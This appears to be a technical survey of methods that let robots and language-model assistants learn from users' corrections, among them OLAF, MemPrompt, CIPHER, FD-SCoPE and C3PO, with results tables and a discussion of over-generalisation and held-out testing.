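The robot had three tasks. It packed a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a ziploc bag, scooped ingredients into a bag of trail mix, and wiped gummy bears off a plate. The researchers ran 20 trials for each evaluation and measured success at several stages of each task. People without a background in robotics or computer science gave the corrections.

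| Task | Success before corrections | Gain with a person correcting it live | Gain after fine-tuning, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the bag | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for all three | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Making trail mix | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for all three | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning the plate | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% for removing the gummy bears | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

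The gains are given as ranges because they differ by stage. The robot never packed all three items before the corrections, but after fine-tuning it did so without help in at least a fifth of its trials. With only 20 trials, each success adds five percentage points, so the smaller gains amount to three extra successes.

For the bag task, the researchers collected 2,028 labelled segments of corrections over three rounds, about 5% of the number in the original data. The original data already included adjustments such as small shifts to the left or right, but the high-level policy rarely used them before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it began to send the low-level policy instructions to open the gripper wider before another attempt, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag. The robot could already make these movements, and the corrections mainly taught it when to make them.

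The wording of the commands helped too. Performance fell when Shi and colleagues replaced the commands with arbitrary code numbers, which removed any similarity between, say, "release the sponge" and "let go of the sponge". A fixed script of commands also did worse than the original high-level policy, by as much as 30 points, because it couldn't react when a step failed.

All the tests used the same three tasks that people had corrected. The objects in the bag task started in random positions, so the robot can't have just replayed a recording. But nobody checked whether learning to pack the bag helped it with a different container, different objects or a different task, or whether it had begun to make adjustments when none were needed. A rise in overall success suggests that such errors did not outweigh the benefits, but it can't rule them out.

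Preferences pose another problem. Users could say things like "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" and the robot would respond. But the high-level policy takes only images as input, and the images don't show who made a request or whether they meant it to apply next time. If the training data contained many such requests, the policy might learn to add extra M&M's for everyone. "Move to the left" is less of a problem, since the position of the sponge usually shows whether the advice applies.

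In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a robot on corrections, using them to change its movements directly. The user of their system, OLAF, watches the robot, presses a button when it goes wrong, and types a correction, such as "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."

GPT-4 receives this sentence, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of possible adjustments, each changing a single direction, rotation or the grip. It picks the adjustment that best fits the correction. People take a second or two to notice a mistake, so OLAF applies the adjustment to every movement in the short stretch before the button press. It then retrains the robot's network on the altered recording and the original demonstrations, so nobody has to perform a new demonstration.

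Liu and colleagues explain why they didn't just keep the sentence as a note. "Move to the left" was right when the goal was on the left, but would be wrong in a later attempt with the goal on the right. OLAF trains on what the robot perceived at the time, which ties the advice to that scene. TidyBot and DROC address the same problem by rewriting the words into something more general. For movements, a trained network can learn conditions that would be hard to put into a sentence, but the owner can't read what it has learned.

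In simulation, the researchers tested OLAF on four tasks with 50 demonstrations and 100 attempts in which the user could make corrections. They compared it with a network retrained on the same attempts without adjustments. They also ran a version in which GPT-4 chose the adjustments without seeing the user's words. Brief corrections named only an object ("Move closer to the cup"), while detailed ones also gave a direction.

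| Task | No adjustments | GPT-4 without the user's words | With brief corrections | With detailed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 73.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Threading | 53.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Placing a square nut on a rod | 41.0% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Using a coffee machine | 16.0% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.0% |

With detailed corrections, the average gain was 17.8 points. But GPT-4 gained 9.4 points without the user's words, so more than half of the improvement came from its own knowledge of the task and from knowing that the last second or two had gone wrong. Brief corrections added only two points to that 9.4. The user's words helped most when they gave a direction that GPT-4 would otherwise have had to work out from the numbers. An evaluation of any system that learns from corrections should include a comparison without the user's words, since otherwise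 the person gets credit for what the model already knew.

In tests on a physical arm, where users could also steer the robot by hand, OLAF raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another. Each figure comes from 34 trials. As in *Yell At Your Robot*, the researchers tested the robot on the tasks where people had corrected it, not on new ones.

### Robots of 2025 and 2026

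Later robots accept a much wider range of remarks. The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* could handle only one overall task description and the kinds of corrections that people had given in its data. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), which had the same lead author and came from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, kept the division into a high-level and a low-level policy but built both on a model trained on images and text.

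To get more variety without more human trainers, the researchers recorded people steering the robot through tasks and cut the recordings into short skills, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. From the images and the name of each skill, a large model generated things a user might have said to prompt it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The researchers trained the high-level policy on these generated remarks. The policy updates its command every second, or as soon as the user speaks, and it can reply aloud. Because it receives images of the scene along with the user's words, it can interpret "that's not trash" as referring to a particular object on the table.

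Shi and colleagues describe a method that lets users interrupt a robot with "leave it alone" and later signal that it may go back to its earlier task. The method helps the robot understand a correction, but it has no step for saving the remark or training on it afterwards. Each correction therefore applies to the current job at most, unless the user repeats it the next day.

By April 2026, Physical Intelligence had again turned spoken guidance into training data. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose robot model that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot completed part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company fine-tuned a high-level policy on the spoken steps, and the robot could then do the task without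 a coach. The company calls the improvement significant but doesn't give a figure for it.

The robot learned a new task this way, but the company reports the result only for the air fryer and doesn't say whether the coaching also helped with, say, a toaster oven. The coaching consisted of step-by-step instructions rather than corrections of mistakes, so the robot received a fairly complete lesson.

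Even the first attempt is hard to classify as generalisation or memory. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material from a public dataset. Those episodes looked quite different from the new task, which suggests the model combined skills it had learned elsewhere. But a held-out test requires knowing what the training data left out, which is difficult with so much data. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes Lucy Shi, one of the company's researchers, as saying that it is very hard to know where the knowledge comes from "or where it will succeed or fail".

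An earlier model, π\*0.6, learned from demonstrations, corrections from human coaches and its own practice. According to Physical Intelligence, it worked for hours without interruption in a new home, folding laundry it had never handled before. That is better evidence of performance in an unfamiliar home than any of the designs from 2023 and 2024 provided. But the result reflects all the training combined, so it doesn't show how far any one correction generalized.

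It can also be hard to tell whether a robot is following the words of a correction at all. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a recent attempt to find out, includes a procedure in which a model watches a robot arm and gives a short correction only when the arm is clearly stuck or has failed. The paper also uses "inverted" corrections, which keep the same target object and destination. If a robot did the same thing after a correction and its inverted version, its recovery would depend little on the correction's wording.

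### A new object, a new task or a new home

The evidence that a correction carries over to a new object is strongest for written lessons. A language model can already classify a beige shirt as light-coloured, so a rule about light-coloured clothes covers it without further training. DROC reuses a stored grasp when a new object looks similar, so the grasp should work for another drawer with the same kind of handle but not for one with an unusual handle. A network trained on corrections could in principle also generalise to a new kind of sponge, but neither *Yell At Your Robot* nor OLAF tested this.

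Applying a correction to a new task is harder, because the new task may need only part of the old lesson. DROC can separate "the robot can only grasp one thing at a time" from the scissors because it represents each in words. TidyBot's rules cover only where things go and whether the robot should place or toss them, so they would not help with making coffee. "Open the gripper wider" would be useful in many tasks, but the high-level policy in *Yell At Your Robot* learned to issue that command from images of a particular set of tasks, so moving to another task might require more corrections even though the command stays the same.

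In a new home, the robot's knowledge of its own body should still apply, but its knowledge of the household may not. The distinction between light and dark clothes would still hold, but a rule that mentions "the closet" would fail if the new bedroom had none. If the owner moves with the robot, she can change that one word in a written rule. If she sells it, the next owner can read the rules and delete those that don't suit him. If the robot instead used a network trained on her corrections, he would have to find her preferences by watching the robot and correct them one at a time.

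## Assistants that store corrections as text and look them up

As an assistant's memory notes accumulate, its software can search them for each new request and add only the matching ones to the model's context, as DROC does for a robot arm. How broadly a correction applies then depends on what the software saved and how it decides that two requests are alike.

Suppose the assistant saves "You should have said welcome" with the remark that prompted it, "Thank you for the tea". A search that compares words may find this correction when the owner asks "Is there any tea?" and miss it when her son thanks the assistant by saying "Cheers for that". A search that compares meanings should do better on both, but it could still bring up the correction when she says "Remind me to thank my sister for the tea".

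Tayal and colleagues divide the saved text into raw logs of what happened, rules drawn from those logs, and skills that the system can run again. With a raw log, the model has to work out the lesson every time it comes up, whereas a rule or skill requires working it out only once, when the software saves it.

### Alexa learns a phrase

Amazon (2020) announced that people would be able to teach its voice assistant, Alexa, what they meant by a phrase. In its example, "Rohit's reading mode" meant 40% brightness to Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist. Alexa would store each definition only for the account of the customer who taught it.

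Amazon's *New Alexa features* describes a similar lesson. A customer asks for the living room light in "study mode". Alexa's software has low confidence in its best guess about that phrase, so Alexa asks what it means. The customer replies that he usually studies at night with the light at 50% brightness. A model extracts "50% brightness" and saves it as the definition. If he had instead asked for a good level for reading, another model would have detected that this wasn't a definition, and Alexa would have asked a simpler question, such as what brightness or colour he wanted.

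The saved definition leaves out the living room, so Alexa can use it in the office, which Amazon presents as the intended generalisation. It also leaves out the night, which the customer mentioned as the time he studies, so it is too broad if he wants a brighter light in the afternoon.

Alexa could also learn from complaints. A customer who taught it to turn on a light after "It's dark in here" could later get the same result with "I can't see anything here". Amazon didn't report how often Alexa was right when it extended a lesson this way. Customers could tell Alexa to forget its latest lesson or all of them, but Amazon mentioned no way to keep a lesson but limit it to one room. Its newer assistant, Alexa+, does let users change a saved note.

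Amazon later extended the feature to tastes, such as "I love Thai food". Tastes are harder to apply than "study mode", because the customer won't repeat the phrase when the preference becomes relevant. The assistant has to decide whether the preference matters for a restaurant search, a recipe or a shopping list.

The original feature would not have helped with the tea. At launch it covered only smart-home devices, and a lesson began when Alexa failed to interpret a request. "Thank you for the tea" is easy to interpret, so it would not have started a lesson.

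### MemPrompt saves the user's own words

GPT-3 could misread simple questions. When asked for a word similar to "good", it might answer "wood", which only sounds similar. In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) gave it a memory of such misunderstandings.

GPT-3 outputs its interpretation of each question along with its answer, so users can spot a misunderstanding even if they don't know the right answer. For example, when asked for a word similar to "good", it might output "the homophone of good is". The user replies that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the software saves the reply under the original question. When somebody then asks for a word similar to "surprised", the software searches for the closest saved question and, if the match is close enough, adds the old reply to the new question. The prompt also includes a few worked examples of how to use such clarifications.

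The user's correction generalises well, even though the software doesn't rewrite it, because it explains what a phrase means. If the user had instead said "you should have said great", GPT-3 would have had to work out from one pair of words that it should look for synonyms.

Madaan and colleagues tested the method with simulated users who gave clarifications after some of GPT-3's mistakes. They also tried filling the prompt with as many recent clarifications as would fit, whether or not they were relevant.

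| Task | GPT-3 alone | With recent clarifications | With MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between words, such as synonyms | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgments, with a category as feedback | 48.3% | Not tested | 60.0% |
| Moral judgments, with a sentence as feedback | 34.4% | Not tested | 45.2% |

The figures for the two word tasks measure how often GPT-3 understood the question. When it did, it nearly always answered correctly too. Selecting the relevant clarification helped a great deal with relations between words but not with unscrambling. Prompts without this selection cost about three times as much.

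The moral judgments were harder because situations that call for the same lesson may have few words in common. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you're studying when you're at a party are both cases of lying to authority. On the task where feedback came as sentences, accuracy with a standard similarity search was 38.5%. Madaan and colleagues then trained a second model to guess the feedback a new situation would receive, and searched for saved feedback that resembled the guess. That raised accuracy to 45.2%, so the better search accounted for 6.7 of the 10.8 points gained over GPT-3 alone.

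The search still made mistakes. In one case, a person was happy to find on Instagram that an ex-girlfriend was less pretty than before. The software retrieved a comment about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 labelled the behaviour acceptable. The reference answer labelled it bad because it involved judging people by their looks. Poor retrieval caused about a third of the misunderstandings that the researchers sampled from this task.

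Each test had only one user. Madaan and colleagues warn that a memory shared between users could contain conflicting clarifications, and that a malicious user could use harmful feedback to control a system, possibly even a home robot.

### CIPHER infers a preference from an edit

People often correct a draft by editing it, without saying why. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method in which a language model guesses the reason for an edit and writes it down.

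The assistant, which runs on GPT-4, drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits it. If the edits are substantial, GPT-4 describes the preference that best explains them, such as "bullet points". CIPHER saves this description with a numerical representation of the source document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their preferences if it finds more than one, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then makes few or no edits, CIPHER saves that preference with the new document. Users can read and change the saved descriptions.

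To test CIPHER, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a simulated user with preferences that depended on the document's source, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a story for young children for news articles. The assistant was not told the source and had to rely on similarity between documents. The summary test used five sources and the email test used four, with 200 documents in each test.

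The table shows the total editing needed, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged over three runs. Both methods that looked up similar documents retrieved five at a time and used the same measure of similarity.

| What the assistant used | Tokens edited in summaries | Tokens edited in emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all earlier edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
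| Raw edits to similar documents | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER's preferences for similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Applying a single preference to every document made the summaries worse than no learning at all. This is over-generalisation, since a style that suits a Wikipedia page doesn't suit a news story for children. Using raw edits helped with summaries but not with emails, and made the prompts much longer. CIPHER did better on both tasks and processed about a third as many tokens for summaries and a sixth as many for emails.

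The researchers also tried retrieving the raw edits and having GPT-4 infer a preference from them just before it wrote. With this method, the summaries still needed 40,747 tokens of editing and the emails 24,292. Inferring the preference at the time of the edit and saving it required less editing.

But CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong. On both tasks, its description was closest to the true preference for the document's source less than half the time, although random guessing would have been right only 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails. Some preferences also seem to have spread between sources. The simulated user wanted summaries of paper abstracts in the style of a tweet, with emojis, and wanted bullet points only for Wikipedia pages. But CIPHER's descriptions for abstracts in rounds 20 and 193 both included bullet points. One possible reason is that CIPHER saves a preference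 again whenever the user accepts the result. If the user doesn't mind bullet points enough to remove them, they stay in the description and can spread to the next document.

In a small test, people also tended to prefer CIPHER's summaries to those based on raw edits. Seven evaluators, recruited through the researchers' personal network, compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of them.

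### Corrections that become programs

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) carefully tests whether stored corrections generalise. Medical reviewers collect clinical trials in tables, which often omit facts that follow from their contents. For example, a table may list the drug nivolumab without recording that it is a PD-1 inhibitor. The researchers' system, FD-SCoPE, derives such facts for a table of 159 records from cancer trials. They tested it on 1,500 questions in 31 families, such as drug class, dosing schedule and type of endpoint (the outcome a trial measures).

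FD-SCoPE first selects the relevant trials with a database query. If it has a saved program for that family of questions and that table column, it runs the program on each trial. Otherwise, its language model, Qwen3.8-27B, may write a new program, which FD-SCoPE accepts if the program's output matches the model's own answers on at least 85% of a few sample rows. If no program passes, the model works out the answer for each row itself.

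When an expert corrects values in an answer, FD-SCoPE groups the corrected values by family and column and asks the model for a short program that reproduces them. If a group has at least six distinct values, FD-SCoPE withholds 30% of them while the model writes the program. It saves the program only if the program reproduces at least 90% of both the values the model saw and those withheld. Some families need only a look-up list, which can't predict values it has never seen. For those, FD-SCoPE requires 95% agreement with all the corrected values. It also saves approved queries as examples for selecting trials later.

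The researchers used a fifth of the questions in each family, 299 in all, for corrections. FD-SCoPE turned these into 24 programs and 72 stored queries. They then froze both collections and tested the system on the other 1,201 questions. The main measure was F1, which reaches 100% only if an answer contains every correct value and no wrong ones.

| Measure on the held-out questions | Before corrections | After corrections |
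|---|---|---|
| F1 for derived values | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| F1 when the exact wording must match | 62.6% | 77.6% |
| Questions with every row correct | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Individual values correct | 84.6% | 92.6% |

FD-SCoPE was no better at selecting trials after the corrections, so the programs produced the gain and the 72 queries made no measurable difference. The larger gain on exact wording suggests that the corrections partly taught the system which labels to use.

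Most of the benefit came from a few families, mainly those that depend on free text. F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1% for dosing schedules and from 56.0% to 88.8% for identifying platinum drugs. Twenty of the 31 families changed by less than one point. One of these, about the role of an endpoint, stayed at 0% because the questions didn't make clear which endpoint column they meant, and saved corrections can't supply information missing from the request.

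### New questions about old trials

These results don't yet rule out memorisation, because the held-out questions were about the same 159 records. If a correction reveals the dosing schedule of one trial, the system could store that answer and repeat it when a new question about the same trial has the same answer.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with programs learned from only half of the trials. On the other half, 84.1% of individual values were correct before the corrections and 90.5% were correct afterwards. With programs learned from all the trials, 91.9% of the same values were correct. So 6.4 of the 7.8 points gained remained without any corrections for those trials, and memorised answers can explain at most a small part of the improvement.

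The experiment separates new trials from old ones, but the new trials may repeat some of the old contents. If two trials both use nivolumab, a list that gives the drug's class will work for both. This generalisation is useful, but it's easier than interpreting a drug name or dosing schedule that appears in none of the corrections. The large gains on free text suggest that at least some programs did more than look up familiar names, although the researchers didn't report separate results for entries the programs had never seen.

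The corrections were also simulated. No clinician used the system. Instead, the researchers supplied reference answers to the 299 questions using functions they had written for each family, so the answers were consistent and a short program could often reproduce them. A doctor might correct only the most obvious mistake, or label the same endpoint differently on different days. The study therefore shows that the system can retain and reuse clean corrections, but not how much effort real corrections would take or how well they would work.

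### The family that fell from 100% to 5.9%

Before the corrections, FD-SCoPE correctly answered all 17 held-out questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block a signal that helps tumours grow blood vessels. After the corrections, F1 for the family fell to 5.9%. Roy Choudhury and colleagues attribute the drop to FD-SCoPE reusing a program learned for a neighbouring family, which they don't name.

This is over-generalisation caused by the lookup. The program may have been right for its own family, but a saved program takes priority over the model's own reasoning. FD-SCoPE returns to that reasoning if the program fails to run, but not if it runs and gives the wrong answer. The check before saving couldn't detect the problem either, because it tested the program only on values from its own family and included no near-scope questions.

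Little of this damage shows in the overall average, because the anti-VEGF family has only 17 of the 1,201 questions. It lowered the average F1 by about 1.3 points, and the average still rose by seven. Across all families, scores improved on 176 questions and fell on 33, so at least 16 of the declines were outside the anti-VEGF family.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must review learned rules alongside their validation record and approve them. That may not be enough to catch this error, because an expert who reads a correct program and sees that it passed its tests has good reason to approve it. The expert would also need to see which other questions the program will answer.

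Another safeguard is to test whether a saved lesson improves the system overall, counting any new errors on cases it already got right. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of test for a language model that corrects speech transcripts. The model itself stays unchanged but reads a short file of rules for each subject, such as financial news or air travel. An optimiser proposes changes to the file and keeps only those that improve the score on separate recordings. The optimiser learns from scored transcripts, with no user involved.

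Most of the rules it kept were instructions to leave the transcript alone. On financial news, 64% of the model's edits damaged correct words when it had no rules, compared with 35% when it used the file. A rule that passes the test can still do harm later. In one set of results, the corrected transcripts were slightly worse than the originals for two of the nine subjects.

FD-SCoPE already had the data for a similar test. The researchers took a fifth of every family for corrections, so the 299 questions should have included about four on anti-VEGF drugs, with their correct answers. Running all 299 again after saving the programs would probably have exposed the fault. Before saving a rule about "welcome", a household assistant could similarly replay exchanges that the owner hadn't corrected and check whether the rule would have made it speak.

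## Training one sentence of feedback into a model: C3PO

Once training has put a correction into a model's weights, the assistant no longer has to search for it or fit it into the context. But there is then no stored entry that someone could read and restrict. In February 2024, Stephan and colleagues at Stanford University gave a clear early account of the problem this causes. Their opening example is the feedback "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that also drops emojis from messages to the user's friends has over-generalised.

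Keeping the sentence in the prompt avoids training, but the model has a harder time working out which feedback applies as the user adds more.

### More obedient in scope, more changed outside it

The researchers first tested existing methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. The simplest was prompting, where each request included the feedback and an instruction to apply it only where relevant. In a variation, the model first had to explain in two or three sentences whether the feedback applied.

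The C3PO paper also tested context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the feedback in its prompt as it would if the feedback were there. Developers had mostly used this for lessons that apply everywhere, such as "Always be nice!" It is riskier with a conditional lesson, such as leaving emojis out of emails to the boss, because if every training example asks for an email to the boss, none of them teaches the model to keep using emojis in other messages.

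The last existing method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on preference pairs. For each in-scope request, the worse response was the model's original one and the better response was a revision that followed the feedback.

For each method, Stephan and colleagues plotted how well the model followed the feedback in scope against how much its behaviour changed out of scope. With the existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more it also followed it where it didn't.

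### From one sentence to a training set

Their own method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), turns one sentence of feedback into a training set that includes situations where the model should change its behavior and situations where it shouldn't.

GPT-4 first lists categories of request that are slightly broader than the topic of the feedback, so that each category can include both requests the feedback applies to and requests it doesn't. In one example from GPT-4's instructions, the topic is direct messages on social media. The category "communicating with strangers via DM" would include only requests within that topic, so the instructions use the broader category "communicating with strangers" instead.

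For each category, GPT-4 then writes in-scope requests and near-scope requests, which are close to the topic but outside it. It must also check the near-scope requests and rewrite any that fall inside the topic. The out-of-scope requests come from an existing public collection and are the same kind of general request regardless of the feedback. In the experiments, each piece of feedback had 32 categories, with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope requests.

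Mistral, the model to be trained, answers every request without seeing the feedback. For each in-scope request, it then sees its answer and the feedback and writes a revision. The original and revised answers form a preference pair. For the other requests, the original answers are a record of how the model behaved before training.

The table shows how this might work for "When someone thanks you, say you're welcome". All the requests and responses are invented.

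| Kind | Request | Original response | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Thanks, the soup recipe worked" | "Great! Shall I save it?" | Favours "You're welcome! Shall I save it?" over the original |
| In-scope | "Thank you for reminding me about the dentist" | "The appointment is at three." | Favours "You're welcome. The appointment is at three." over the original |
| Near-scope | "Write a card thanking my sister for the flowers" | A short card | Preserves the original |
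| Near-scope | "What do people in Spain say when someone thanks them?" | "Usually 'de nada'." | Preserves the original |
| Out-of-scope | "How long should I boil an egg?" | "About eight minutes for a firm yolk." | Preserves the original |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the First World War end?" | "In November 1918." | Preserves the original |

### The loss

Training adjusts the weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. C3PO adds up three losses, one for each kind of request:

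L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

L_SFT is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, the average of −log π(y|x), where y is the model's original response to the request x. It pulls the model towards its original behaviour, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly it does so for the two kinds of request.

L_DPO brings about the change that the user asked for. For a request x with the revised response y⁺ and the original response y⁻, it is

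L_DPO = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before training and π is the model being trained. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the revised response has become, and the second does the same for the original response. The function σ turns their difference, scaled by β, into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the revised response and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1, the value used in these experiments. The loss would keep falling if the gap between the two logarithms widened.

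A small β can push the model well beyond what the revisions themselves contain. Stephan and colleagues show that, in theory, the best model for this loss gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × (π₊(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^(1/β)

where π₊ is the original model when it is revising with the feedback in view. Say it begins 20% of its replies to thanks with "you're welcome" on its own, and 60% when it revises. If β is 1, the best model does so 60% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 90%, and at 0.1 it is practically 100%. This helps with a lesson that should always apply, but a request for slightly warmer emails could lead to gushing ones. In practice the model goes through the data only once, so it needn't get that far.

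### Results

The researchers tested the methods on 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each piece applied only in some contexts, such as "Always use some heart or kiss emoji when texting my girlfriend Maddie". They held back a fifth of the requests in each category for testing.

Each test compares the adapted model's response with the original model's. For 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length or particular words, a simple program could check which response complied. For the others, GPT-4 judged which response followed the feedback better. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means the adapted model follows the feedback much better than the original. *In-scope adherence* is the average score on in-scope requests. *Out-of-scope change* is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope requests together, and lower is better. The overall score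 is the average of in-scope adherence and one minus the out-of-scope change.

| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Prompting, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation, with original responses to preserve | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
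| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

A model that ignored the feedback completely would score 0 on the first two measures and 0.5 overall. Prompting did only slightly better than this, and DPO alone did worse.

According to the paper's summary, C3PO reduces over-generalisation by 30% while following feedback about as well as prompting does. The table suggests that the reduction is larger and that C3PO follows feedback less well than prompting. Out-of-scope change fell from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 0.353, or 70%, and in-scope adherence fell by about a sixth.

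When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, the out-of-scope change halved, but the model also ignored feedback that did apply. Adding original responses to context distillation involved a similar trade-off. That version preserved the same kinds of response as C3PO but trained on the revised responses without pairing them with the originals. Its in-scope adherence was 0.367, compared with C3PO's 0.563, so the pairs seem to have helped considerably.

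DPO alone trained on the preference pairs but had no examples of behavior to preserve. Unsurprisingly, it changed the model's behavior the most on out-of-scope prompts, but it also followed the feedback worst on in-scope ones. One possible reason is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Training can make both less likely, as long as the original's probability falls further, and the model may then produce something that resembles neither. Training on original responses, as C3PO does, would have penalized this drift.

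These scores measure whether a response follows the feedback, but give little information about its quality. For example, one piece of feedback asked for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a health clinic. In the paper's sample from C3PO, the first answer introduces a list of programmes with "These programs include:" but lists none before the next question.

### How hard to hold the model back

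Stephan and colleagues found that λ₁, the weight on out-of-scope requests, and λ₂, the weight on near-scope requests, both had to be above zero. But raising λ₂ beyond 0.1 sharply reduced in-scope adherence and barely reduced over-generalisation any further. The value of λ₁ mattered less, and they set it to 0.2.

They also tried a stricter way of preserving behaviour. At every word of the original response, the trained model had to match the original model's probabilities for all possible next words, not only the one in the response. The trained model then followed the feedback substantially less well on requests where it applied. Apparently, the model must be able to change slightly on other requests to learn the new behaviour at all.

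Another experiment tested whether a model could follow two pieces of feedback at once. C3PO leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of numbers that the software adds to those weights. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of two pieces of feedback and added both to the model. Over ten such pairs, the combined model followed each piece of feedback almost as well as a model with only one adapter, and its behaviour outside the feedback's scope changed no more. If this held for larger numbers of adapters, a household could keep one per correction and remove any that caused trouble. But the test was small, and it doesn't establish what happens with dozens of corrections or with two that conflict.

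### GPT-4 decides where the feedback applies

The boundary is fairly obvious in the table of invented requests. It is less clear if the owner says "Thanks in advance for turning down the heating" before the assistant has done anything. GPT-4 might class that as in-scope or near-scope, or not generate it at all. Its choice goes into the training data as if the owner had made it herself, and she sees only the result. Misclassifying a request can do more harm than omitting it, because if GPT-4 puts a request she meant to include in the near-scope set, training teaches the model to keep its old response.

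This problem was smaller in the experiments than it would be in a home. GPT-4's instructions contain a topic, such as "texting my boss Jared", taken from the part of the feedback that specifies where it applies. "You should have said welcome" has no such part. Before C3PO could start, someone or something would have to turn it into "When someone thanks you, say you're welcome", and most of the uncertainty about her meaning lies in that step.

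The test can't detect a wrong guess either, because GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope test requests in the same batches as the training requests and also judged most of the responses. A low out-of-scope change therefore shows that the model learned GPT-4's boundary. Checking whether this matches the user's boundary would require asking the people who gave the feedback. A user wouldn't want to review 960 near-scope requests, but could look over half a dozen borderline ones before training begins.

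### Learning from what users type next

C3PO dates from early 2024, and newer models may be better at judging when feedback in their prompt applies, but they may still apply it too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested models on preferences that a user had expressed earlier in a long conversation. The models scored lower on questions that required them to infer a related preference than on questions that called for the stated one. When several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were reminded to consider the user's preferences, they scored higher on inferred preferences than they had on stated ones without the reminder. So at least part of the difficulty was that, without a reminder, the models failed to use what they had read.

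In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on the messages people send after a response, rather than on feedback written as a general instruction. This appears to be the strongest successor to C3PO, and it fits the owner's sentence better than C3PO does because she also spoke after the event.

The method relies on the fact that a model often knows how to improve its response once it has read the user's complaint. Suppose someone asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. The software then shows the model the original question together with the objection, and measures how likely it now finds each word of its earlier response. For the word yᵢ, the training signal is

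Aᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) )

where x is the conversation up to the response and o is the user's next message. If a word had a probability of 50% before the objection and 5% after it, Aᵢ is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the objection makes a word more likely, training reinforces it. The model thus learns to respond as though it had foreseen the complaint, and nobody has to write a preference pair.

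Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained signs of feedback. The conversations provided about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows scores for two of the models before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
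| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The larger model improved on everything, while the smaller one got somewhat worse at mathematics and coding. The conversations were valuable as training data because of the users' reactions. The responses came from older models, and when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

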